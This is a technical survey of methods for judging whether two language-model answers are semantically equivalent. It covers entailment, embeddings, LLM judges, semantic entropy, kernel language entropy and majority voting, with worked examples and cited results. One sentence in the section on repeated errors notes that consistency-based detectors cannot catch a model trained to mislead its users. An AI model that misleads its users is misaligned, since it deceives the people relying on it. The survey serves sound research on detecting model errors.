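# Deciding when two AI outputs mean the same thing

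## What it takes to say that two outputs mean the same

A language model that receives the same question several times will usually word its replies differently. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives three replies a model may produce to "What is the capital of France?": "The capital of France is Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid". The first two give the same answer, though they have little in common beyond the word "Paris". The first and the third contradict each other, though they differ in a single word. Comparing the wording of two replies is therefore not enough to tell whether they mean the same thing. People can tell at a glance in such cases, but evaluations of AI systems can involve thousands of outputs, so researchers mostly use software to make the judgement.

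Several kinds of work depend on deciding whether two outputs mean the same thing. Researchers estimate how sure a model is by sampling many answers and grouping those that agree. Voting schemes return the most common answer among the samples, so they have to count differently worded versions of an answer together. Graders check whether a free-form reply agrees with the reference answer stored with a test question. A rewording test puts a question to a model in new words, and its result means little unless the question's meaning stays the same. In debate, a proposed way of supervising AI, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who has to notice if the meaning of a debater's claim changes during the argument. People who assemble training data remove items that repeat others in different words.

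A false merge treats two texts as the same when they differ in the respect that matters, and a false split treats two texts as different when they agree in that respect. Counting shared words would produce both errors on the French replies. It would merge a reply that says Paris with a similarly worded one that says Madrid, and split two replies that both say Paris in different words.

Which differences in meaning matter depends on what the comparison is for. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the grouping method put them in separate groups. The researchers considered this a mistake because the exact day was probably irrelevant to the question, but they add that the split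 would have been right in other contexts. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) sets the standard for each task in advance. It treats two replies to a multiple-choice question as equivalent if they select the same option, even if their reasoning differs. Someone checking the reasoning would need a different standard.

### Equivalence relations and similarity scores

A relation between pairs of texts sorts them into groups that do not overlap if and only if it is an equivalence relation, as Liu (2025) points out in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*. Such a relation is reflexive (every text is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A) and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). Having identical characters is an equivalence relation, but Liu finds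 it too strict because it separates "Water is vital to human survival" from "Humans must have water to survive". A looser relation, which treats two texts as equivalent when each is true if and only if the other is, also has all three properties.

A similarity score is a graded number for how alike two texts are. It becomes a yes-or-no verdict only when someone sets a threshold, and the verdicts that result need not be transitive. Take three answers to the BSkyB question:

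- A: "It launched on 1 October 1998."
- B: "It launched in October 1998."
- C: "It launched in 1998."

Suppose a method counts two outputs as having the same meaning if they score at least 0.85. If A and B score 0.90, B and C score 0.88, and A and C score 0.70, the method counts A and B as having the same meaning, and also B and C, but not A and C.

Grouping the answers based on these verdicts requires a rule, and the choice of rule changes the groups. If any chain of passing pairs forms a group, all three answers go together, even though A and C failed as a pair. If every pair within a group must pass, B could go with A or with C, and the scores don't determine which. A common shortcut compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, so the result depends on the order. The order A, B, C groups A with B and leaves C alone. Starting with B puts all three together,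 and the order C, B, A groups C with B and leaves A alone.

Numerical tolerances have the same defect. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts a numeric reply if it lies within 1% of the reference answer. Under that rule, 100 matches 100.9, and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 does not match 101.8. This does no harm in grading, where every reply is compared with one fixed reference, but it would matter to anyone who used the rule to sort replies into groups.

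Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compare each new answer with only the first member of each group, on the ground that sameness of meaning is transitive. They concede in an appendix that their software's verdicts are not strictly transitive and that the groups might depend on the order of comparison, though they saw no noticeable trouble in practice. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also assumes transitivity but fixes the order, taking answers from most to least probable and comparing each with the most probable member of every group. Liu collects a verdict on every pair and treats each verdict as partly random, with one probability of "same" for equivalent texts and another for texts that are not equivalent. Liu then recovers the groups from these noisy verdicts using spectral clustering, a technique for finding densely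 linked regions in a network. The user has to estimate the number of groups separately and supply it as an input.

### How each method reaches a verdict

The simplest method compares characters and needs no training. A program normalises both texts, typically by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and extra spaces, then checks whether they match. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tried two versions that ignore capitals. Exact match accepts a reply identical to a reference answer, and "contains" accepts a reply with a reference answer anywhere in it. With "Paris" as the reference, exact match rejects both correct French replies, while "contains" accepts them and rejects Madrid. However, "contains" would also accept "It's not Paris, it's Lyon". It is also not symmetric, so it can be used for grading but not directly for grouping.

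An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, classifies whether the second of two texts follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It is trained on sentence pairs that carry these labels. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes two widely used collections, one with 570,000 pairs and one with 430,000 drawn from a range of spoken and written genres. Since entailment runs one way, a single classification cannot establish that two texts mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues therefore run the model in both directions and count two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other, which is called mutual entailment. They also place the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. Mutual entailment in the logical sense is an equivalence relation, but the classifier's errors can keep its results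 from forming one.

Even without errors, the test can be too strict for some uses. In the BSkyB example, the full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) uses the higher of the two directional scores, so entailment in one direction is enough when an answer merely adds detail. This relaxed rule removes some false splits, such as the one between "1998" and "1 October 1998". But it is not transitive, because it would also match "1998" with "3 May 1998", which is incompatible with "1 October 1998".

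An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that related texts lie close together. In the system that Reimers and Gurevych built, a language model processes each sentence separately, and by default the program averages the model's output vectors into one. During training, two copies of the network with the same weights process a pair of sentences, and the developers adjust the weights until a small classifier can tell from the two embeddings whether the sentences entail or contradict each other or do neither. Afterwards the classifier is no longer needed. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

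$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Closeness between embeddings reflects how related two sentences are, and two sentences about the capital of France are closely related even when they name different cities. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) lists the use of similarity as a proxy for equivalence as a limitation of embedding methods. A standard encoder also processes the answer without the question. Hoche and colleagues trained one that processes both together and places correct answers to a question near each other and wrong answers further away.

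Geometry limits how far a chain of cosine verdicts can stray. Angles obey the triangle inequality: the angle between $x$ and $y$ is at most the angle from $x$ to $z$ plus the angle from $z$ to $y$. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) turns this into a bound on the similarities themselves, which *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) writes as

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y) \ge \cos\big(\arccos \mathrm{sim}(x,z) + \arccos \mathrm{sim}(z,y)\big)$$

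If the pairs A–B and B–C both score at the threshold $t$, the similarity of A and C can be as low as $2t^2 - 1$. This minimum is 0.445 for a threshold of 0.85 and 0.805 for a threshold of 0.95. A stricter threshold narrows the gap, but the minimum stays below the threshold for every positive $t$ under 1.

An LLM judge is a large language model with a prompt that asks for a verdict. Its developers trained it to continue text and follow instructions in general, so the wording of the prompt has to specify the relation. Farquhar and colleagues ask whether one answer entails the other, which calls for two queries per pair. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* asks whether two answers "give the same answer to the question", and computes a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its first word:

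$$e = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

A score of at least ½ counts as a match. Chandak and colleagues deliberately made their grading prompt one-sided. A reply matches if it has at least as much information as the reference, so the reply "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but the reply "dog" does not match the reference "Labrador". This rule suits grading but would be wrong for forming groups.

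*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the model all the answers at once instead of comparing them in pairs. Its prompt asks the model to assign each answer one group number and to ignore hedges, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" belongs with "Paris is the capital of France." The groups cannot overlap because each answer gets only one number, but a second run might group the answers differently.

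The amount of computation depends mainly on whether a model has to process the texts in pairs. The table gives the number of model runs needed to compare N texts with each other.

| Method | Model runs | N = 20 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | none | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings with cosine similarity | N | 20 | 10,000 |
| LLM judge, one two-way question per pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 190 | 49,995,000 |
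| Entailment model in both directions | N(N − 1) | 380 | 99,990,000 |
| LLM judge, all texts in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1, if they fit |

Reimers and Gurevych estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor with a model that runs once per pair. Embedding the sentences took about 5 seconds, and computing the cosine similarities took another 0.01 seconds. The difference is tolerable for a single question. For 20 sampled answers, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.2 seconds with an entailment model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds with their encoder. Comparing each new answer with only the first member of each group also saves many comparisons when the answers fall into few groups.

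### Measuring agreement with people

To find out how good a method is, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. The obvious statistic, the percentage of cases in which the two agree, can mislead. If 70% of the replies in a test are correct, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with people 70% of the time and has learned nothing about any reply, as Chandak and colleagues point out. They and Thakur and colleagues use Scott's π instead, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

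$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p$ and $q$ are the two raters' rates of answering "same" (or "correct"). The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The better-known Cohen's κ has the same form but computes chance agreement from each rater's own rates separately. Thakur and colleagues used it in an earlier version of their paper but dropped it because its baseline includes the average difference between the raters, which is part of what they want to measure.

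Suppose people examine ten pairs of answers and label seven "same" and three "different". A method gives the seven pairs scores of 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.70, and the three pairs 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.85, it makes one false merge (0.90) and one false split (0.70), so $P_o$ is 0.8. The people and the method each label seven of the ten pairs "same", so $P_e$ is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and π is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. A method that labelled every pair "same" would reach 70% agreement, but its π would be −0.18.

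AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks cases and needs no threshold. In this example, it is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" pair scores higher than a randomly chosen "different" pair. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to choose one of each. The "same" pair scores higher in all 14 combinations with the "different" pairs at 0.60 and 0.40, and in four of the seven with the "different" pair at 0.90, so AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. A perfect ranking gives 1 and an uninformative score gives 0.5. In work on uncertainty, the cases are usually single answers, and Farquhar and colleagues interpret AUROC as the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one.

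A method can have a good AUROC and still give bad verdicts. Raising the threshold in the example to 0.95 leaves the ranking unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.86, but the method then merges only one of the seven equivalent pairs and agrees with people in four cases out of ten.

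## Measuring a model's uncertainty by grouping its answers

The probability a language model assigns to an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as its content, so it doesn't directly show how sure the model is of the content. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues proposed adding up the probabilities of all answers that share a meaning, then measuring how widely the probability is spread across different meanings. They called this measure semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues, a team that included all three of its inventors, revised it in 2024.

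Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that names the French capital as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy is 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" share one meaning with a combined probability of 0.9, and "London" has the remaining 0.1.

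Farquhar and colleagues use the measure to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D instead.

### From sampled answers to a score

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. They draw one more answer at 0.1, which favours the likeliest wording, and grade this answer as the model's reply. A program then sorts the ten samples into groups:

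1. The first answer forms a group of its own.
2. The program takes the next answer and checks it for mutual entailment with the first member of an existing group.
3. If each answer entails the other, the new answer joins that group.
4. If not, the program tries the next group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until every answer has a group.

Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all match and 45 if none do.

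The order of the answers can affect the result, because the program compares each new answer only with the first member of each group and adds it to the first group that matches. In the BSkyB example, the order that puts all three answers together gives a score of 0, which indicates complete certainty, while an order that leaves one of them on its own gives 0.64, which indicates considerable doubt.

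Once the groups exist, there are two ways to compute the entropy. The probability-weighted version adds up the probabilities $P(s_i \mid x)$ of the sampled answers in each group $C_k$ and divides by the total for all $M$ samples:

$$\tilde p(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{s_i \in C_k} P(s_i \mid x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(s_i \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k \tilde p(C_k) \log \tilde p(C_k)$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long answers get very small probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues compensate by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of adding them, but concede that this has little theoretical justification. The 2023 version estimated the entropy differently, by averaging $-\log p(C_k)$ over the groups $C_k$, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one.

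The counted version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the texts. It replaces the probability of a group by the share of the samples in it, where $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$:

$$\mathrm{DSE} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{M} \log \frac{n_k}{M}$$

Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities, but leaving them out seems to make little difference. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues computed each group's share with and without these probabilities for five models and four datasets. On average, the two methods assigned at most 5.3% of the probability to different groups.

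Suppose ten answers to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" consist of seven that name Charles Darwin, two that name Alfred Wallace and one that names Thomas Huxley. The counted entropy is

$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose four of the seven read "Charles Darwin" and three read "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859". The longer answer entails the shorter one, but not the reverse. Mutual entailment therefore splits the seven into groups of four and three, and the score rises to about 1.28, although the model's uncertainty about who wrote the book hasn't increased. Splitting a group raises the score by the group's share of the answers times the entropy of the split, here 0.7 × 0.68. False merges lower the score. If the program grouped the Wallace answers with all seven Darwin answers, the score would fall to 0.33.

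Semantic entropy predicted errors better than the alternatives Farquhar and colleagues tried. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. For these results, the prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which limits the differences in detail that cause false splits.

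Longer texts must first be split into claims, because two paragraphs may agree on only some of the claims they make. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and broke them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The researchers grouped these answers with the original claim and averaged the entropies over the six questions. They relaxed the grouping rule so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This keeps "Charles Darwin" in the same group as the longer answer.

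### Comparing the groups with a person's

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment classifier by hand-labelling 300 samples from each of two datasets. It was right for 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of those from CoQA, whose questions refer to a passage of text. When answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.5, the classifier's accuracy on 100 classifications fell to 61%, because many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. A high temperature produces more varied answers, but fewer meaningful ones to group. In their tests, the method predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5.

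Accuracy on pairs does not show how well a method groups a whole set of responses. McCabe and colleagues assembled 131 questions that each have more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and called the set POTATO. They collected 100 responses to each question from GPT-4o-mini, and a human annotator grouped the responses by meaning. The table compares automatic groupings with the annotator's for the questions whose responses had more than one meaning.

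| Method | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, entailment model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mutual entailment, LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs on which the method and the annotator give the same verdict. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is the geometric mean of two shares. The first is the share of the method's merged pairs that the annotator also merged, which false merges reduce. The second is the share of the annotator's merged pairs that the method also merged, which false splits reduce. Normalised mutual information measures how much can be learned about one grouping from the other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The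 radius is the largest cosine distance at which the embedding method links two responses.

An agreement of 0.85 means that the entailment model and the annotator disagree on about 740 of the 4,950 pairs formed by a hundred responses to each question. The figure is not corrected for chance, so some of the agreement may be accidental. The embedding method does about as well at its best radius, but its mutual information drops from 0.71 to 0.27 when the radius triples. Only one person grouped the responses, so it is also unclear how closely two people would have agreed.

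Using few samples causes a separate error. Ten answers may miss some of the meanings that a model would produce if asked more often, and the counted formula gives those meanings no weight. McCabe and colleagues compared the formula with the probability-weighted entropy of 100 samples and confirmed that it usually gives too low a value. Their correction adapts a method that ecologists use to account for species they have not yet seen. If $f_1$ of the $n$ answers are alone in their group, the meanings already seen have an estimated total probability of $1 - f_1/n$, which is 0.9 in the Darwin example. Scaling down the observed shares by this factor, and giving rare groups more weight because a sample could easily have missed them, raises the score from 0.80 to about 1.00. The researchers' own variant came closer to the 100-sample value than the counted formula did for all five models on all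 four datasets.

False splits raise the uncertainty score and missing meanings lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Correcting only for missing meanings could therefore make the score less accurate. False splits also inflate the correction, because an answer left alone in its group looks like a rare meaning, and the correction uses rare meanings to estimate how many others the sample missed.

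### Scores that avoid a yes-or-no verdict

One way to avoid false splits is to drop the groups and use graded similarities directly. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, list three pairs of answers that mutual entailment separates. In one pair, both answers state that mitochondria supply energy to cells, but only one adds "in the body". All three pairs have cosine similarities between 0.89 and 0.97. Grewal and colleagues therefore define uncertainty as one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of sampled answers.

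With Llama 3.1 8B and each method at its best threshold, the new score accepted 78% of the correct answers to a set of real search queries and 26% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% and 17% for semantic entropy. High similarities for equivalent answers are useful only if contradictory answers score lower. None of the three examples is a contradiction, so they are not evidence that this happens.

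Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues proposed a different graded measure in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024). It treats the answers as points in a network and connects them with links whose strength reflects how closely they are related. In the version that McCabe and colleagues describe, each direction of a pair contributes 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral verdict and 0 for a contradiction, so the weight $W_{ij}$ of a link ranges from 0 to 2. The calculation then takes three steps:

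$$L = D - W, \qquad K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\mathrm{Tr}(e^{-tL})}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total weight of each answer's links. The matrix exponential models heat spreading through the network for a time $t$, faster along strong links. Dividing by the trace makes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ add up to 1. The last expression, the von Neumann entropy, is the ordinary entropy of those eigenvalues. When the answers are closely linked, one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest and the entropy is low.

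With only two answers and $t = 0.3$, the value that Nikitin and colleagues consider a reasonable default, the two measures compare as follows.

| Relation between the two answers | Link weight | Kernel language entropy | Counted semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0.54 | 0 |
| One entails the other, neutral in reverse | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Neutral in both directions | 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
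| Contradiction in both directions | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy treats an answer that adds a detail the same way as a contradiction, while kernel language entropy scores it closer to full agreement. The absolute kernel scores mean little, since even two equivalent answers score 0.54, but ranking questions from certain to uncertain doesn't require equivalent answers to score zero. Semantic entropy is the special case of kernel language entropy in which the kernel consists of separate blocks, one for each group of answers.

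McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven measures by how well they flagged wrong answers. Kernel language entropy was among the top three, while both versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh. A simpler measure, which uses graded entailment scores to estimate how many different meanings the answers contain, was also in the top three.

### Improving the comparison instead of the formula

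In September 2026, Hoche and colleagues argued that work on these formulas had overlooked the more important part. They describe every method of this kind as an operator followed by an aggregator. The operator $s$ compares two answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ to a question $x$ and fills a table $S$ of pairwise scores, and the aggregator $F$ turns the table into one measure of uncertainty $U$:

$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

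Semantic entropy, its counted version and kernel language entropy are different aggregators, but all three normally take their operator from an entailment model trained for another purpose. Other methods compute an entropy from a table of cosine similarities between embeddings, which come from either a general sentence encoder or the internal activations of the model that wrote the answers.

To test these operators, Hoche and colleagues built four sets of answer pairs whose relation they knew. For the first, they took 1,000 correct answers and had a model replace only the key fact, such as changing Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. For the second, they found 491 pairs of correct and incorrect answers that end in the same four words, such as two sentences that credit different actors with a film role. The third pairs the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, and the fourth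 pairs a full sentence with the bare name stored as the reference answer. The table gives mean similarities, with the researchers' own encoder in the last column.

| Pairs | Good operator | Existing operator | Mean similarity | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key fact replaced | low | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different answer, same ending | low | Internal activations | 0.87 | 0.35 |
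| Shortest and longest correct answer | high | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Sentence and bare reference | high | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The sentence encoder gave an average similarity of only 0.36 to the pairs in the last row, where a sentence and a name give the same answer. It rated contradictory sentences as far more alike on average. No similarity threshold could correct that ordering. This result also weakens the case for the similarities of 0.89 to 0.97 that Grewal and colleagues reported, though they used a different encoder.

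The entailment model's trouble with length could also affect Liu's spectral clustering method. Liu proves that the entropy computed from noisy verdicts approaches the value for the true groups as the number of texts grows. The proof assumes that every equivalent pair is equally likely to get a "same" verdict. If a model regularly separates short answers from long ones, this assumption fails, and more samples would reinforce the pattern of errors instead of averaging it out.

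Hoche and colleagues trained a new operator without collecting any judgements about sameness of meaning. They drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 3,160 questions, and an LLM judge marked each answer right or wrong against the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong answer. In each training example, the encoder processes the question together with a right answer $a$, another right answer $p$ and a wrong answer $n$, and training reduces the loss

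$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(a,n) - \cos(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero once the similarity between the two right answers is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity between the right answer and the wrong one. The wrong answer responds to the same question and often has a similar structure, so the encoder cannot separate right answers from wrong ones by topic and has to detect the fact that differs.

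Much of the improvement comes from using wrong answers to the same question as negative examples. With an aggregator based on cosine similarities, the untrained encoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.679. Training raised it to 0.705 when the negative examples were answers to other questions, and to 0.759 when they were wrong answers to the same question. Training only on pairs of right answers lowered it from 0.679 to 0.650. Removing the question from the input lowered AUROC by only 0.017.

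The researchers then put the new operator into seven existing methods and tested each on 18 combinations of models and datasets, some involving questions about images. The AUROC improved in 120 of the 126 cases, and the best mean among the methods rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Semantic entropy went from 0.610 to 0.726, and the better of two variants of kernel language entropy went from 0.682 to 0.756. The gap between these two aggregators shrank from 0.072 to 0.030, which supports the claim that the comparison matters more than the formula. At least three of the six failures came from a method that uses only a single answer and took a weight for each word from the encoder. It got worse for all three models on one dataset.

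These gains are relative to weak baselines. On one dataset, the original semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Hoche and colleagues computed it with an entailment model and did not limit the length of the answers, although their own tests show that such a model fails under that condition. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment in their main experiments because it agreed well with human raters. The new encoder has not been compared with a judge of that kind.

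Semantic entropy still needs a threshold to turn the encoder's similarities into groups. The training loss depends only on differences between similarities, so it does not determine the threshold. Hoche and colleagues chose 0.5 in advance. For the counted version, the AUROC was 0.656 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.724 at 0.5 and 0.751 at 0.7, the highest threshold they tried. This range is almost as large as the gain from the new operator.

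### Questions with several correct answers

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. This is reasonable for questions about the author of a book or the capital of a country, but it fails for every question in POTATO. "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct replies to "Name a continent on Earth", so the method would present them to the encoder as equivalent. One POTATO question, which asks for a piece by Beethoven, has 722 correct answers.

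Merging different correct answers could help flag errors. If a model replies "Africa" five times and "Asia" five times, and both are correct, mutual entailment produces two groups and a score of 0.69, which suggests doubt. An encoder that treats all correct answers as equivalent would give a score of 0. But this encoder would measure whether two answers are equally acceptable, so it would make false merges if used to measure how varied a model's answers are.

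The training labels can also cause false splits. If the reference answer is "1 October 1998" and the judge rejects "1998" as incomplete, the two dates get opposite labels, and training pushes them apart. The encoder learns the judge's standard for how much detail an answer needs. The harm from either problem depends on how many of the 1,720 training questions have several answers or a disputed level of detail. The POTATO responses could be used to test the first problem directly, because a person has already sorted them by meaning.

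### When a model repeats the same error

All these measures are based on whether a model's answers agree with each other. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Its semantic entropy is then zero, the same as for a model that is always right, so no threshold can separate the two. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't detect such errors, or cases where training has taught a model to mislead its users.

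*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the original answer. The label depends on the grouping method, because if the method wrongly judges that even one of the 15 samples differs in meaning, a self-consistent error will be labeled inconsistent.

Kuhn and colleagues' results suggest how often a model's samples can all agree on a wrong answer. For the CoQA questions that their model answered incorrectly, the ten samples fell into 1.77 groups on average. Every question has at least one group, so for at least 23% of these questions, all ten samples were placed in a single group. Some of these may not be real errors, because the automatic grading matched human grading only 89% of the time on this dataset, and false merges may have hidden some disagreement.

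Better grouping does not solve this problem and can make it more visible. A poor operator that splits a repeated error by its wording raises the uncertainty score and flags the error by accident, while an accurate operator groups the answers and gives a low score. Hoche and colleagues regard the low score as correct, since it is meant to reflect the model's confidence even when misplaced. Their encoder's training data had no matching pairs of wrong answers, so they checked whether it would group them. It scored two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France at 0.980, and two naming Paris at 0.975. This is a single example with simple rewordings. If the encoder tended to separate repeated errors in harder cases, its AUROC would rise for a reason unrelated to meaning.

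## Majority votes over free-form answers

A system can also use the groups behind semantic entropy to choose an answer, by returning one from the largest group. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this kind of vote for reasoning problems, called self-consistency. They prompt a model to write out its reasoning before its answer, sample several outputs, extract the final answer from each and return the most common one. The idea is that sound reasoning can take many routes to the right answer, while mistakes are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer. With 40 samples per question, the model PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 56.5% when it wrote one answer by always choosing the most likely next token.

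For $m$ extracted answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes a rule for when two answers count as equal. Wang and colleagues' prompts contain worked examples that end with "The answer is", and most outputs follow this format. For arithmetic, their program takes the first number after these words, and for commonsense questions it takes the whole string. They limit the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggest that it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

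### How grouping errors change a vote

Suppose a model answers this question ten times: "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 15:40. How long is the journey?" Four samples give "130 minutes", the result of subtracting 1410 from 1540. The other six are right but are split evenly between "90 minutes", "1.5 hours" and "an hour and a half". A vote over strings returns "130 minutes", which has four votes against two for each of the others. A program that groups the answers by duration returns 90 minutes, by six votes to four.

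If a share $p$ of the samples is right and spread evenly over $k$ wordings, each wording gets $p/k$ of the votes. A wrong answer with a single wording and a share $q$ wins if $q > p/k$. For example, with $p = 0.6$, $k = 3$ and $q = 0.4$, each correct wording gets 0.2 of the votes and the wrong answer wins with 0.4.

False merges can also reverse a vote. Suppose four samples give the right answer, "90 minutes", three give "130 minutes" and three give "1.30 hours", which is 78 minutes. The right answer wins with four votes. But if the program keeps only the digits, both wrong answers become "130", which wins six votes to four.

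A vote tolerates more grouping errors than semantic entropy does, because an error matters only if it changes the winning answer. If eight samples are right and two are wrong, splitting the eight into two groups of four doesn't change the answer, although it raises the entropy.

No rule for grouping answers helps if a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* therefore spreads about 40 samples over several models. Of 586 teams of strong and similarly capable models, 92% were more accurate than a majority vote over samples from their best member alone, though the average gain was only 1.3%. The tests used tasks on which a program can compare final answers directly. With free-form answers, voting by exact string match would have an extra problem, because each model may word the same answer differently.

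### Extending the vote to longer texts

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) replaced vote counting with a prompt containing all of the model's responses and an instruction to select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". With eight samples, this worked about as well as an ordinary vote on GSM8K (90.2% compared with 90.4%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%.

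The prompt doesn't define what makes two responses consistent. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the answers are lists of names, and no two lists are identical. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others, which is reasonable but relies on overlap rather than equivalence. For summaries, asking for the most detailed response worked better than asking for the most consistent one.

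The method also produces no vote count, so it doesn't show how close the decision was. On GSM8K its accuracy fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, which Chen and colleagues attribute to long prompts and imperfect counting. Later results vary by model. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B choose among five responses on seven benchmarks. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the average score from 43.4 to 48.4 when Llama had written the responses, but only from 68.4 to 69.4 when GPT-4o had written them.

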